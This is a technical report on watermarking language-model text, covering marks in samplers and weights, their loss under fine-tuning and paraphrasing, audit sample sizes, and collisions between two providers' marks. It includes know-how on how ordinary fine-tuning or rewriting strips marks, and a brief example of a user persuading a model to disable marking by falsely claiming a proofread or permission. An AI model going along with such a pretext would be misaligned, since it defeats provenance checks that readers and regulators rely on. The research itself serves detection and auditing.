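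Training could still help decide when to mark. A provider could train its model to classify each request as a light proofread or a full paraphrase, and use the result to switch the keyed sampler on or off. This would be a fairly natural way to apply the EU's exemption for standard editing. But a user who wants an unmarked paraphrase could describe it as a proofread, or claim to have special permission, and the model might then turn the mark off. A safer design would always apply the mark and use the classification only to change the message it carries, for example "translation" or "edit".

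### What retraining does to a mark in the weights

People download open-weight models largely to change them. They compress the models to fit smaller computers, merge them with other models, and fine-tune them (train them further on new text). Gloaguen and colleagues call a mark durable if the detector still finds it after such changes.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical argument that a mark in the weights can be very hard to remove. The mark is in the biases of the last layer, which are constants that each raise or lower one token's score in every context. Christ, Gunn and colleagues add a random number to each bias, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε, and the list of these numbers is the key. Marked text will contain more of the tokens that got large positive numbers, so the detector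 adds up the numbers for all the distinct tokens in a text.

To remove the mark, an adversary has to move the biases back towards their original values. Christ and colleagues assume that the adversary doesn't know which way that is. In their model, the adversary's beliefs about the original biases follow a normal distribution centred on the marked ones, so every direction looks equally promising. With n tokens in the vocabulary there are n dimensions to search, and a step in a random direction takes the adversary only about 1/√n of its length towards the goal. The adversary therefore has to change the biases by nearly √n times as much as the marking did, which ruins the model. (For a vocabulary of 50,000, √n is about 220.)

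They tested this on two small open models from Meta, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, with stories, essays and code of around 300 tokens. When ε was 0.5 or more, the detector found at least 80% of the smaller model's marked answers, excluding those with fewer than 20 distinct tokens. They then simulated an attack on the larger model by adding random noise to the biases. When the noise was as large as the mark, the detection rate stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. At ε = 1, noise twice as large as the mark reduced the text's quality score from about 60 out of 100 to zero, but the detector still found at least half of the answers.

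The assumption is the weak point because someone who fine-tunes a model on ordinary text knows something about the right direction, since ordinary text shows what unmarked language looks like. Christ and colleagues accept that the proof needs an adversary with limited knowledge of good text, since otherwise the adversary could train a new model from scratch. Their proof for detection from text also covers only an adversary who changes just the biases. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open-weight model has biases in its last layer, so in practice the mark would sit in an added part that is easy to spot and leave out.

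Gloaguen and colleagues tested this mark and several others against changes that users commonly make. The table gives detection rates for three of them on Llama 2 7B, at a false positive rate of 5%. GaussMark adds random noise to weights deeper in the network. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights.

| Change to the model | Distilled green lists | Last-layer biases | GaussMark |
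|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Removal of half the weights | 98–100% | not tested | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, LoRA, 2,500 steps | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, all weights, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, all weights, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
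| Fine-tuning on web text, all weights, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

Compressing a model barely affects the marks, because compression is meant to keep the model's output the same. Fine-tuning all the weights on general text removes most of the signal within 500 steps. Fine-tuning on mathematics appears to weaken the mark less, partly because the test texts were news. The mark fades fastest in the subject of the fine-tuning, and when Gloaguen and colleagues tested on mathematics instead, they found a significant drop there too.

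Xue and colleagues traced the loss to the training text. Fine-tuning a marked Llama 3 8B on ordinary text destroyed the mark, while fine-tuning it on marked text preserved it. Ordinary text contains many tokens that the mark disfavours, and every one of them nudges the model's probabilities back to where they were. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, give the effect a formula. Let d be the boost that the mark gives to each token's raw score, and r the change that later modification makes to it. The expected evidence per token then changes by approximately

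Cov(d, r),

the covariance of the two under the marked model's probabilities. If fine-tuning tends to lower the tokens that the mark raises, the covariance is negative and evidence is lost. Changes unrelated to the mark do little harm at first. The formula matched the direction and rough size of the average loss that Shekhar and colleagues measured after fine-tuning. A user doesn't need to know that a mark exists to remove it this way.

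### Attempts to make learned marks last

One approach is to train the mark into the model for longer. In a trial with GPT-2, a small older model, Gloaguen and colleagues increased the distillation from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion, over 200 times as much. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detection rate was 91–96% instead of 66%. The gain was much smaller after the same amount of fine-tuning on web text, where the rate was 79–84% instead of 73%.

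Developers can also simulate changes to the weights during training to make the mark more durable. Xue and colleagues estimate which change would most weaken the mark, and train the model to keep the mark despite it. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, their detection rate was 37%, compared with 23% for the best earlier method, at a false positive rate of 5%. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, use a similar approach for merging. At each training step they blend the model with its unmarked original in random proportions and require the blend to produce marked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average. But in their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on a single subject still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% in that subject and 28–40% in others.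 *MarkTune* (2025), which trains a model to carry a stronger form of GaussMark, also reports good resistance to changes in the weights.

OpenStamp did well in its developers' own tests. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, the detector still found 100% of its news continuations at a false positive rate of 1%. It found 70% of the model's answers to instructions, compared with 9% for distilled green lists. The results for instructions are the relevant ones for rewriting, because "paraphrase this paragraph" is an instruction.

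The latest results, from November 2026, are worse. Shekhar and colleagues fine-tuned OpenStamp models on web text for 500 steps with LoRA, the gentler method. Detection fell to 28.8% on Llama 2 7B and 11.6% on Mistral 7B. Their texts were only 64 tokens long, which makes detection harder, but detection stayed at 86–95% after compression and light pruning under the same conditions. They also derived an upper limit on the share of marked texts that a detector would miss after a given change to the model, but in their experiments the limit was always 100%, so it did not guarantee any detection. No published method yet keeps a mark reliably detectable through ordinary fine-tuning on general text.

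### Marks that pass from one model to another

Training can also mark a model by accident. Developers often train new models on the output of existing ones, and if that output is marked, the new model learns a little of the pattern.

Sander and colleagues tested this with three marks applied in the sampler: their own, plain Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text, all with a window of three tokens. Under each scheme, a 14-billion-parameter teacher generated worked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. After filtering out bad solutions, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter student on the 2,000 to 2,400 that remained. To look for the mark in the student, they fed it the training solutions one token at a time, recorded its most likely next token at each step, and scored those predictions with the teacher's key. All three marks left a clear trace, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for the team's own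 scheme.

That p-value depends on scoring between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens, and it corresponds to a z-score of about 22. Since z grows with the square root of the length, a signal of the same strength in a text of 400 tokens would give a z of only 0.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from chance. Reaching a threshold of 4 would take 45,000 to 70,000 tokens, about the length of a short book. Other text would probably need even more, because the test used the same solutions that the student had trained on. The method can show a provider that someone has trained a model on its output, but if that student paraphrased the bridge paragraph, the teacher's detector would almost certainly find nothing.

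Short windows carry a greater risk, because a second model can learn the mark and produce harmful text that is then attributed to the first. Gu and colleagues had Llama 2-Chat 7B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, write text marked with one-token green lists, and trained a less careful model on it. The second model gave harmful answers to 71% of a set of toxic questions, while the original gave none. The harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 at a median length of 593 tokens. A detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1% would miss more than half of them but still attribute many to the wrong model. Gu and colleagues conclude that a mark should be used only to show that some model wrote a text, not to hold a particular model responsible. Marks with the longer windows that providers now use are much harder to pass on, which is one more reason for a convention to specify the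 window.

### Who could stop the mark

The answer depends on the person's access to the model as well as on the place of the mark.

| Who wants unmarked text | Mark in the sampler | Mark in the weights | Rule taught to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a provider's service | Can't stop it by asking | Probably can't stop it by asking | May be able to persuade the model |
| The provider | Can change a setting | Can serve an unmarked version of the model | Can change the instructions or retrain |
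| Someone who downloads the weights | Can use an ordinary sampler | Can fine-tune the model, and may remove the mark by accident | Can change the instructions or retrain |

For a provider that runs its own service, the sampler is the best place to apply the mark. A mark in the weights would be weaker and harder to test statistically, and the provider would have to check it again after every round of training. The user who asked B not to watermark the bridge paragraph would get a marked paraphrase unless B had let its model decide whether to mark it.

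Putting the mark in the weights is worthwhile only when someone other than the model's developer runs the sampler. The mark is then present by default for people who download the model and use it unchanged, or compress it to run on a laptop. There is little assurance that the fine-tuned versions other developers build and share will still mark their output. Gloaguen and colleagues counted nearly 200,000 edited models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2025, with more than 200 million downloads in total.

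## Testing whether a rewrite carries the rewriting model's mark

Even if provider B marks every paraphrase, its detector may miss the mark, because the source text limits the model's choice of words. How much the source limits that choice depends on the model, the text and the task, so someone has to measure it.

### What detectors find in unedited text

Detection rates for unedited text that a model wrote freely give a rough upper limit for rewrites. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the figures OpenAI published for textGrain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (about 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI said the rates were "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, which leave less choice of words. OpenAI's *Our approach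 to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

textGrain limits how far the key can influence each choice. The provider sets a budget, which is a share of each token's entropy, and the sampler leaves the rest to chance so that the same prompt can still produce different answers. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out what this design costs. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) still carries the mark, and the model's chance of picking anything but its favourite token is about n^(−q). As texts get longer, the best possible detector succeeds if

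p + q < 1/2 for textGrain, and 2p + q < 1 for Gumbel-max.

When every token carries the mark (p = 0), the model's freedom can shrink almost as fast as 1/n under Gumbel-max without the mark becoming undetectable, but only as fast as 1/√n under textGrain. So the two schemes differ most when the model has little choice, as in a close rewrite. But Gumbel-max has this advantage only with a better detector than the usual sum of scores, which has the same limit as textGrain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to a detail of textGrain's construction, not to the budget itself.

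Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, keeps the ones it accepts and then adds one of its own. The added tokens are hard to mark with the same key. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *TextSeal2*, the successor to Meta's TextSeal, on 200-token answers to everyday questions. They used an open Qwen model with 9 billion parameters and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and adjusted the watermarking schemes to produce equally varied answers.

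| Scheme | Detection rate, ordinary decoding | Detection rate, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

The supplied tokens had a separate key for the three older schemes. With OpenAI's method for speculative decoding, textGrain reached 84%, but the large model accepted fewer drafts, which slows the service down. A provider's published rate may therefore not hold for its live service.

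Mistral also compared its scheme with SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2, and its 91–95% at 256 tokens was the best result. Its scheme also did best on two open Qwen models. Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have each tested their own scheme against others and found it at least as good as the rest, which is a reason to have someone else do the testing. None of these rates was measured on rewrites.

### How strongly a rewrite takes the mark

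The main evidence on rewrites is Meta's rephrasing study, published by Fernandez and colleagues in December 2025 and presented at ICML 2026. They told each model to rephrase a text while strictly preserving its meaning, style and structure. The models came from four open-weight families (Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and SmolLM2) and ranged from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The watermarking schemes included green lists, SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max, each with a two-token window, and two variations on green lists, DiPMark and MorphMark.

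Most of the comparisons used 100 passages of about 200 tokens from Dickens's novels. Fernandez and colleagues measured detection by the p-value. They measured fidelity with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using a language model's internal representations, and by how predictable the rewrite was to a separate model, given the original. They dropped any rewrite that was more than 25% shorter or longer than its source, so the results describe rewrites that were at least roughly successful.

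With ordinary random sampling, Gumbel-max gave the best combination of fidelity and detection. Small models produced stronger marks, but this may matter little in practice, because the flagship models people use for rewriting are probably much larger than most in the study. The Gemma 3 models hardly ever produced strong marks at any size, because their output has very low entropy.

The strongly marked rewrites changed the meaning of the original in ways that the fidelity scores only partly reflected. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rewrote a passage of *A Christmas Carol*, the watermark test gave a p-value of 0.0007, and the rewrite's similarity score was 0.925 out of 1. In the original, Scrooge sits before "a very low fire indeed; nothing on such a bitter night". In the rewrite the fire is still very low, but its flames are "burning with a fierce intensity". An auditor who relies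 on a similarity score would miss this contradiction and count the rewrite as faithful.

Extra computing can improve the balance between text quality and the strength of the mark. An ordinary sampler fixes each token as it is generated, whereas beam search keeps several drafts, extends each of them and retains the most probable. Fernandez and colleagues found that beam search gave better text at the same strength of mark for every scheme they could combine it with, which excluded Gumbel-max because it is deterministic. This is practical for a publisher marking its archive, but probably too slow for a chatbot that has to answer at once. They also tried ignoring low-entropy tokens at detection, which brought only modest gains.

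The Wikipedia results are easier to compare with the rates for unedited text. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote paragraphs in four languages using Gumbel-max, and the analysis covers about 1,000 rewrites of 400 to 600 tokens. Temperature is a sampler setting. Setting it below 1 sharpens the model's probabilities, while setting it above 1 flattens them, so unlikely words are chosen more often. The table gives median p-values.

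| Temperature | English | Spanish | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.0002 | 0.00004 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| 1.2 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |

At a temperature of 0.8, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would miss more than half of the English rewrites, even though they are at least twice as long as the passages of which textGrain's detector caught 80%. Raising the temperature makes the mark much stronger but loses more of the meaning, especially outside English. As the temperature rose from 0.8 to 1.2, the similarity score fell from 0.96 to 0.95 in English and from 0.91 to 0.84 in Russian. Some of the difference between the languages may come from the score itself, which is probably more accurate for English. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, said in an interview for *China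 Science Daily* that settings tuned on English would need retuning for Chinese (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*).

A rough calculation suggests that the source text takes away roughly half the watermark evidence per token. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is a z-score of 3.1. With TextSeal2, 91% of texts passed it at 200 tokens, which implies a typical score of about 4.4. By the square-root rule, a typical text of 500 tokens would score about 7. The median English rewrite at temperature 1.0 had about 500 tokens and a z-score of 3.6. If rewriting also halved the evidence in textGrain's psychology passages, the detection rate would drop from 80% to about 23% at 200 tokens, and from 95% to about 37% at 400.

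"Half" is only a guide, because the two figures come from different models and texts, and it can be far off. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama rewrote 500-token excerpts from Dickens's novels, the average p-value was around 10⁻¹⁹, stronger evidence of a mark than the unedited text gave in the calculation. The loss may range from almost none of the mark, when a small model rewrites fiction loosely, to most of it, when a large model rewrites an encyclopedia article closely.

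Another problem is that models start to summarise long documents instead of rephrasing them. The same Llama model returned only 70% of the length when it rewrote 4,000-token excerpts in one piece. In 500-token chunks, it returned 86%, with a much stronger mark and a meaning closer to the original. The test used only five excerpts of each length, but one would expect a shorter rewrite to have a weaker mark, since fewer new tokens provide less evidence.

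### Code

To measure how poorly watermarking works on code, Fernandez and colleagues had models rewrite 1,138 short Python programs that came with tests, and counted how many rewrites still passed. The table shows the results for Gumbel-max at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detection rates cover only the rewrites that passed their tests.

| Llama model | Still works, temperature 1.0 | Detected | Still works, temperature 1.4 | Detected |
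|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 59% | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 81% | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| 8 billion | 92% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
| 70 billion | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The largest model wrote good code at every temperature, but the detector did not find the mark in any of it. This is partly because the programs were short, averaging only 80 tokens in the larger of the two collections. A mark in code has to go into choices such as variable names. At a temperature of 1.4, for example, the 8-billion-parameter model renamed a variable from "tc" to "databaseOfDiscountedValues" and made many similar changes. The detector found the mark with a p-value of 8 × 10⁻¹¹, but the program no longer worked.

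Including the broken programs would have made the mark look much easier to detect. For the smallest model at temperature 1.4, the detection rate was 72% for all rewrites but 29% for the working ones, because failed programs often contain repeated or garbled text that raises the score. Tests of rewrites should therefore report the rate for usable output separately.

### Paraphrasers trained to leave a mark

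A developer can train models specifically to mark what they rewrite, instead of adding a key to an ordinary model's sampler. In *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) trained two small paraphrasers, each with 1.1 billion parameters, to write in slightly different ways. One paraphraser writes the sentences that stand for 0 in a binary message, and the other writes those that stand for 1. A third model, the decoder, predicts which paraphraser wrote each sentence.

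The three models learn together. In each round, the paraphrasers rewrite texts with random messages, and the decoder trains on the results. The paraphrasers then train by reinforcement learning, with the reward

0.1 × (number of bits the decoder reads correctly) + (similarity to the original).

Over many rounds, they settle on differences that the decoder can recognise and that do little harm to the meaning.

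Xu and colleagues tested the method on news texts of 128 tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 98.0% of the rewrites. They also applied two existing sampler marks to a single 1.1-billion-parameter paraphraser. The detection rates were 25.9% for green lists and 61.4% for a scheme that draws on a fixed sequence of random numbers. The trained pair's rewrites also stayed closer to the original meaning. Xu and colleagues note that the comparison is indirect because neither sampler mark was designed for marking existing text. Still, the two lower rates are more evidence that a sampler mark can be weak in a short rewrite.

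The messages averaged 5.6 bits, and the decoder read 95.6% of the bits correctly. If errors are independent, it would read about 78% of the messages without a mistake. That is enough for a label such as "translation", and a provider could repeat the label in longer texts so that the decoder reads it more reliably.

No formula gives the false positive rate of a trained decoder, and the detection rate falls as the allowed false positive rate is lowered. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the detection rate was 78.0%. The lay summary of *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (ICML 2025) gives a detection rate of over 99.99%, but that number is the AUC of a version that repeats the message. An AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can be almost perfect while the detector misses many texts at the threshold in use. A provider would also have to send rewriting requests to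 these special models, and train a new pair whenever it wanted better paraphrases.

### Designing an audit

To test whether B's rewrites carry B's mark, an auditor needs B's service, with its usual settings, and B's detector. The detector may be harder to get. OpenAI gives access to its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case, and according to Rijo the tool reports only whether it finds a mark.

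The source texts should be human writing, because an existing mark in the source might interfere with the new one. Texts from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are very unlikely to come from a chatbot, but models may have memorized parts of famous ones like *A Christmas Carol*. Unpublished essays or reports from before that date avoid both problems. The selection should include both ordinary prose and subjects that allow little choice of words, such as mathematics and law.

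The auditor then fixes the tasks, such as proofreading, paraphrasing, summarising and translating, and the exact instructions for each. The auditor should measure the length of the finished rewrite, because the detector analyses only that text and a 2,000-token article may produce a 200-token summary. Rewrites of 200, 400 and 1,000 tokens would allow a comparison with the published rates and show how detection rises with length. The auditor should also report how many requests the model refuses or answers with unusable text. People should read a sample of the rewrites to check that they kept the original meaning.

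Rewrites alone can't show why a detector succeeds or fails, so the test needs some comparisons:

- *Human controls.* These are texts that people wrote, in the same language and genre and of the same length as the rewrites, and they give the detector's false positive rate. For translations into French, the controls should be French texts, preferably human translations, and not the English originals.
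- *Fresh text from the same model.* If the detector finds 90% of fresh texts but 40% of paraphrases of the same length, the task is what weakens the mark. If it finds few of either, the mark is weak in general or B may not be applying it.
- *Rewrites with the mark switched off.* OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers, leaves the mark off unless the customer turns it on. An auditor can run the same requests both ways and check that the detector responds to the mark and not to the model's style. This would not prove that ChatGPT applies the mark in the same way.

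The auditor should fix the threshold before seeing any results, because someone who has seen the scores can choose a threshold that makes the rewrites look as strongly or as weakly marked as possible. If the detector returns only a verdict, the provider should state its target false positive rate in advance and leave the detector unchanged during the test. The controls must exclude any texts the provider used to choose its key or set its threshold, because the detector will look more accurate on them than on new text.

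A low detection rate may mean that the model had little choice of words or that the provider exempts the task from marking, as the EU allows for translations. Testing longer texts can help distinguish the two, because a weak mark becomes easier to detect with length, while the detection rate for unmarked text stays near the false positive rate at any length.

### How many texts the audit needs

To estimate a rate r to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

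n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m²

texts. For a detection rate of around 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 rewrites. If the auditor has no idea what the rate will be, the safe choice is to plan for 50%, which needs 385.

The auditor needs that number of rewrites for each combination of task and length to be reported separately. Four tasks at three lengths make twelve combinations, so the audit needs about 3,000 rewrites, or 4,600 on the safer plan. The auditor can use the same source texts for several tasks.

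Measuring the false positive rate takes many more texts because false positives are rare. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000025, or about 1,500 human texts. The detector should flag about 15 of them, in which case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.6%. With only 246 human texts, the auditor would expect two or three false positives, and even finding none would be compatible with a true rate of 1%.

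Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rate Mistral uses, to within half its value would take more than 15,000 human texts. Testing only whether the rate is below 0.1% takes fewer. If the true rate were 0.1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no false positives in 3,000 human texts. Finding none is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is lower, though a single false positive would make the test inconclusive.

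These calculations assume that the texts are independent, but ten passages from one author share a vocabulary and a subject, so a key that happens to favour that author's phrases will raise all ten scores. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)c, where k is the number of passages per author and c is the correlation between them. With ten passages per author and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the number of rewrites needed from 246 to 467 and the number of human controls from 1,500 to nearly 2,900. It is therefore better to take one passage each from many authors. Rewrites are easy to produce, so most of the auditor's effort will probably go into finding writing by that many people in every language the audit covers.

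## Testing what happens to the old mark and when two marks meet

When a user asks provider B's model to paraphrase provider A's marked text, an auditor can look for two marks, A's and B's. The rewording breaks up A's mark, even if B's model adds no mark. The two marks may also interfere with each other, which researchers call a collision. An auditor can't tell from the finished text alone which effect weakened a mark, so a test has to separate them.

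### How much of the old mark survives editing

A's detector gives each token a number that depends on that token and on the h tokens before it, where h is the length of the window. If an editor changes any of these h + 1 tokens, the detector computes a new number that has nothing to do with the choice A's sampler made. Suppose the edits replace a share q of the tokens, scattered at random. Each token then has a chance of 1 − q of still being there, and the chance that a whole run of h + 1 tokens is intact is

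(1 − q)^(h+1).

This is the share of the old mark's signal that survives. The broken runs score like unmarked text, so the spread of chance scores stays about the same and the expected z-score is multiplied by this share.

The two sentences about the council and the old bridge allow a quick check. Ten of the nineteen words in the paraphrase also appear in the original, so 1 − q is 0.53. For a window of one token, the formula predicts that 28% of the word pairs survive, and 5 of 18 do, which is also 28%. For a window of two it predicts 15%, and the true figure is 2 runs of three words out of 17, or 12%. For a window of four it predicts 4%, which is less than one run in so short a sentence, and none survives. (A paraphrase also moves words around, which the formula ignores.)

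### OpenAI's word-replacement test

OpenAI tested how well its textGrain mark survives in 400-token texts when synonyms replace some of the words. According to 樊, the detector found the mark in 92% of the unedited texts, 66% of those with 10% of their words replaced, and 17% of those with 25% replaced. Rijo reports that OpenAI's figures are for a target false positive rate of 1%.

The survival formula comes close to these results. At a false positive rate of 1%, a text needs a z-score of 2.33 to pass. If 92% of texts pass and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the typical score is 3.73. With a window of two tokens, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 0.9³, or 73%, of the signal. The typical score drops to 2.72, and 65% of texts still pass. The table repeats the calculation for other windows.

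| Window | Signal left, 10% replaced | Detection rate | Signal left, 25% replaced | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 81% | 76% | 56% | 41% |
| 2 tokens | 73% | 65% | 42% | 23% |
| 3 tokens | 66% | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| 4 tokens | 59% | 45% | 24% | 7% |
| OpenAI's measurement | | 66% | | 17% |

This calculation is an illustration, and the good fit at two tokens doesn't establish textGrain's real window. OpenAI counted words, while the formula counts tokens, and a synonym may take up more tokens than the word it replaces. Synonyms also tend to replace words for which the model had real alternatives, and those words carry most of the mark. Either effect could make a short window look longer. The calculation also leaves out differences in how strongly texts are marked to begin with.

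textGrain's design does fit the assumption behind the formula. As Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe it, the key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table of random numbers, with one row for each block. The key also picks a column. The sampler then tilts the probabilities towards blocks with high numbers in that column, as far as the entropy budget allows, and draws the token partly by fresh chance. The detector rebuilds the table and looks up the number for the block that contains the token. Changing a word in the window replaces the whole table. Changing the token itself usually moves the lookup to another block. In their own version of textGrain, Sander and colleagues used 256 blocks, so a synonym would land in the original block only about once in 256 times. They had to rebuild the scheme because its code wasn't public, and tested it with a window of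 three tokens.

If two providers' marks start out equally strong, the one with the longer window will fade faster under editing. The published version of SynthID-Text, on which Claude's mark is based, has a window of four tokens.

### What length and better detectors can recover

A longer text can compensate for lost signal, but it may have to be much longer. The z-score grows with the square root of the length, so a text that keeps a share s of its signal must be 1/s² times as long to reach its former detection rate. With a window of two tokens and a quarter of the tokens replaced, s is 0.42 and the text must be 5.6 times as long, or about 2,250 tokens instead of 400. With a window of four tokens and a paraphrase as thorough as that of the bridge sentence, the text would have to be over 600 times as long, or about 245,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels.

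The mark also survives better when edits are concentrated in one place than when they are scattered. If an editor rewrites one 100-token paragraph of a 400-token text, a quarter of the tokens change, but nearly three quarters of the signal remains. By the same calculation as before, the detection rate would be about 68%, compared with 23% for scattered changes. The detector for TextSeal2, Meta's scheme, can also search a document for marked stretches. Sander and colleagues test overlapping passages of increasing length and correct the result for the number of passages tried. This search suits a report in which a second model has rewritten only some of the sections.

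Part of the loss comes from the way detectors add up their scores. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that, for any fixed level of editing, the best possible detector's miss rate falls faster with text length than the miss rate of textGrain's simple sum. They propose a detector that achieves this faster rate without knowing how much of the text has changed.

But no detector can make up for a thorough rewrite. In their analysis, even when the model has plenty of choice at every token, detection requires the share of positions that keep the mark to be well above 1/√n for a text of n tokens. For 400 tokens, 1/√n is 5%, and by the formula the bridge paraphrase would leave about 4%.

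The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how heavily someone has edited a text. Sander and colleagues point out that a sampler can combine several keys with windows of different lengths, and that editing breaks the long windows first. If one key has a window of one token and another a window of four, and both were equally strong in the original, their signals after editing should differ by a factor of (1 − q)³. If the four-token key's signal is 42% as strong as the one-token key's, q is about 25%. A detector could then report that it had found A's mark in a text that somebody had since reworded, which would be more useful to a reader than reporting only that the mark was present.

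Paraphrasing by a language model is a harsher test of a mark than replacing words with synonyms. When Sander and colleagues had a model paraphrase marked answers, almost none of the marks survived. They had expected this of any scheme that scores exact runs of tokens.

### An experiment with two marks

*Lost in Overlap* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested collisions between marks before most providers marked their text. One model wrote marked text, a second model rewrote it with its own mark, and both detectors then checked the result. For comparison, the second model also rewrote the same texts without adding a mark. The texts continued passages from web pages and had at most 128 tokens. In the main results, Llama 2 13B did both the writing and the rewriting.

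The tests used three schemes that each raise the scores of some tokens. The first is the green-list scheme with a window of one token. The second uses a single fixed green list for the whole text. The third uses a small trained network to choose which tokens to favour, based on the meaning of the preceding text. Each scheme had a weak setting, which adds 2 to the favoured tokens' raw scores, and a strong setting, which adds 5. In an even choice between a green and a red token, the green one's chance rises to 88% with the weak setting and 99.3% with the strong one.

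The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for texts with a weak old mark. The new mark is the green-list one.

| Old mark (weak) | Old mark before rewriting | Old mark after unmarked paraphrase | After weakly marked paraphrase: old / new | After strongly marked paraphrase: old / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 99.9% | 72% | 53% / 20% | 4% / 97% |
| Fixed list | 95% | 49% | 37% / 28% | 15% / 97% |
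| Meaning-based | 88% | 59% | 56% / 25% | 12% / 97% |

The old marks survived the unmarked paraphrase far better than those in the TextSeal2 test. The paraphrases were probably light. By the survival formula, the figures for the first two schemes imply that the second model kept more than half of the original wording. The windows were also as short as possible, at one and zero tokens.

Adding a new mark damaged the old one further. This comparison is fair because the same model paraphrased the same texts with and without a new mark. A strong new mark almost erased the old one. Luo and colleagues explain this as a competition in which each mark shifts the choice of words towards its own pattern, until the text no longer fits the older one.

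The survival formula suggests a more concrete reason. A strong green-list mark multiplies the odds of every green token by about 148. When the source's own word is red, the paraphraser usually replaces it with a green one, even if the green word fits less well, so a strong new mark raises q. It also makes the text more surprising to a language model. Perplexity, which measures this, rose from 7.0 for unmarked paraphrases to 15.7 for those with a strong green-list mark. Luo and colleagues say that quality stayed largely stable, which is hard to reconcile with perplexity doubling.

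A different kind of rewriting weakened the old mark much less. Luo and colleagues hid 60% of the words in a text and had a smaller model fill the gaps while adding its own mark. The average z-score of a weak green-list mark fell only from 4.14 to 3.88 when the new mark was also a weak green-list mark, and to 3.52 when the new one was strong. If 60% of the words had changed, the formula would leave 16% of the signal, or a z-score of about 0.7. The smaller model must have put back the original word most of the time. An auditor should therefore measure how many words differ in the finished text, regardless of the rewriting instruction.

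They also paraphrased texts several times in a row, adding a mark each time, and each mark became harder to detect with every later rewrite. If each rewrite replaces a quarter of the tokens and the window is two tokens long, the first mark keeps 42% of its signal after one later rewrite, 18% after two and 8% after three.

### Can an old mark keep a new one out?

*Lost in Overlap* concludes that it is much harder to mark a text that already has a mark. The weak green-list scheme left a detectable mark in 99.9% of freshly written texts, but in no more than 25.1% of paraphrases of text that already had the meaning-based mark. Luo and colleagues suggest testing for an earlier mark by trying to add a weak one. If the weak mark can't be detected afterward, the text probably already had a mark.

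The two figures don't establish that an old mark makes a new one harder to add, because one is for text that the model wrote freely and the other is for paraphrases. A paraphraser has less choice of words whether or not its source is marked. A comparison with weakly marked paraphrases of unmarked text would settle the matter. If the old mark does interfere, that would be a problem for any convention, because the texts that most need B's mark, those from another provider's model, would be the hardest for B to mark.

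Xu and colleagues tested a green-list mark on paraphrased news texts and got a similar detection rate, 25.9%, at the same false positive rate. The model was different and the strength of the mark may have been too, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a rate of about 25% can occur without an old mark.

The results for strong old marks support the same conclusion. If an old mark keeps a new one out, a stronger old mark should do so more effectively. When Luo and colleagues raised the strength of a green-list old mark from 2 to 5, the share of paraphrases with a detectable weak green-list new mark rose from 19.8% to 21.5%. For a weak fixed-list new mark, the share fell slightly, from 48% to 44%. The largest drop was for the meaning-based new mark, from 90% to 79%.

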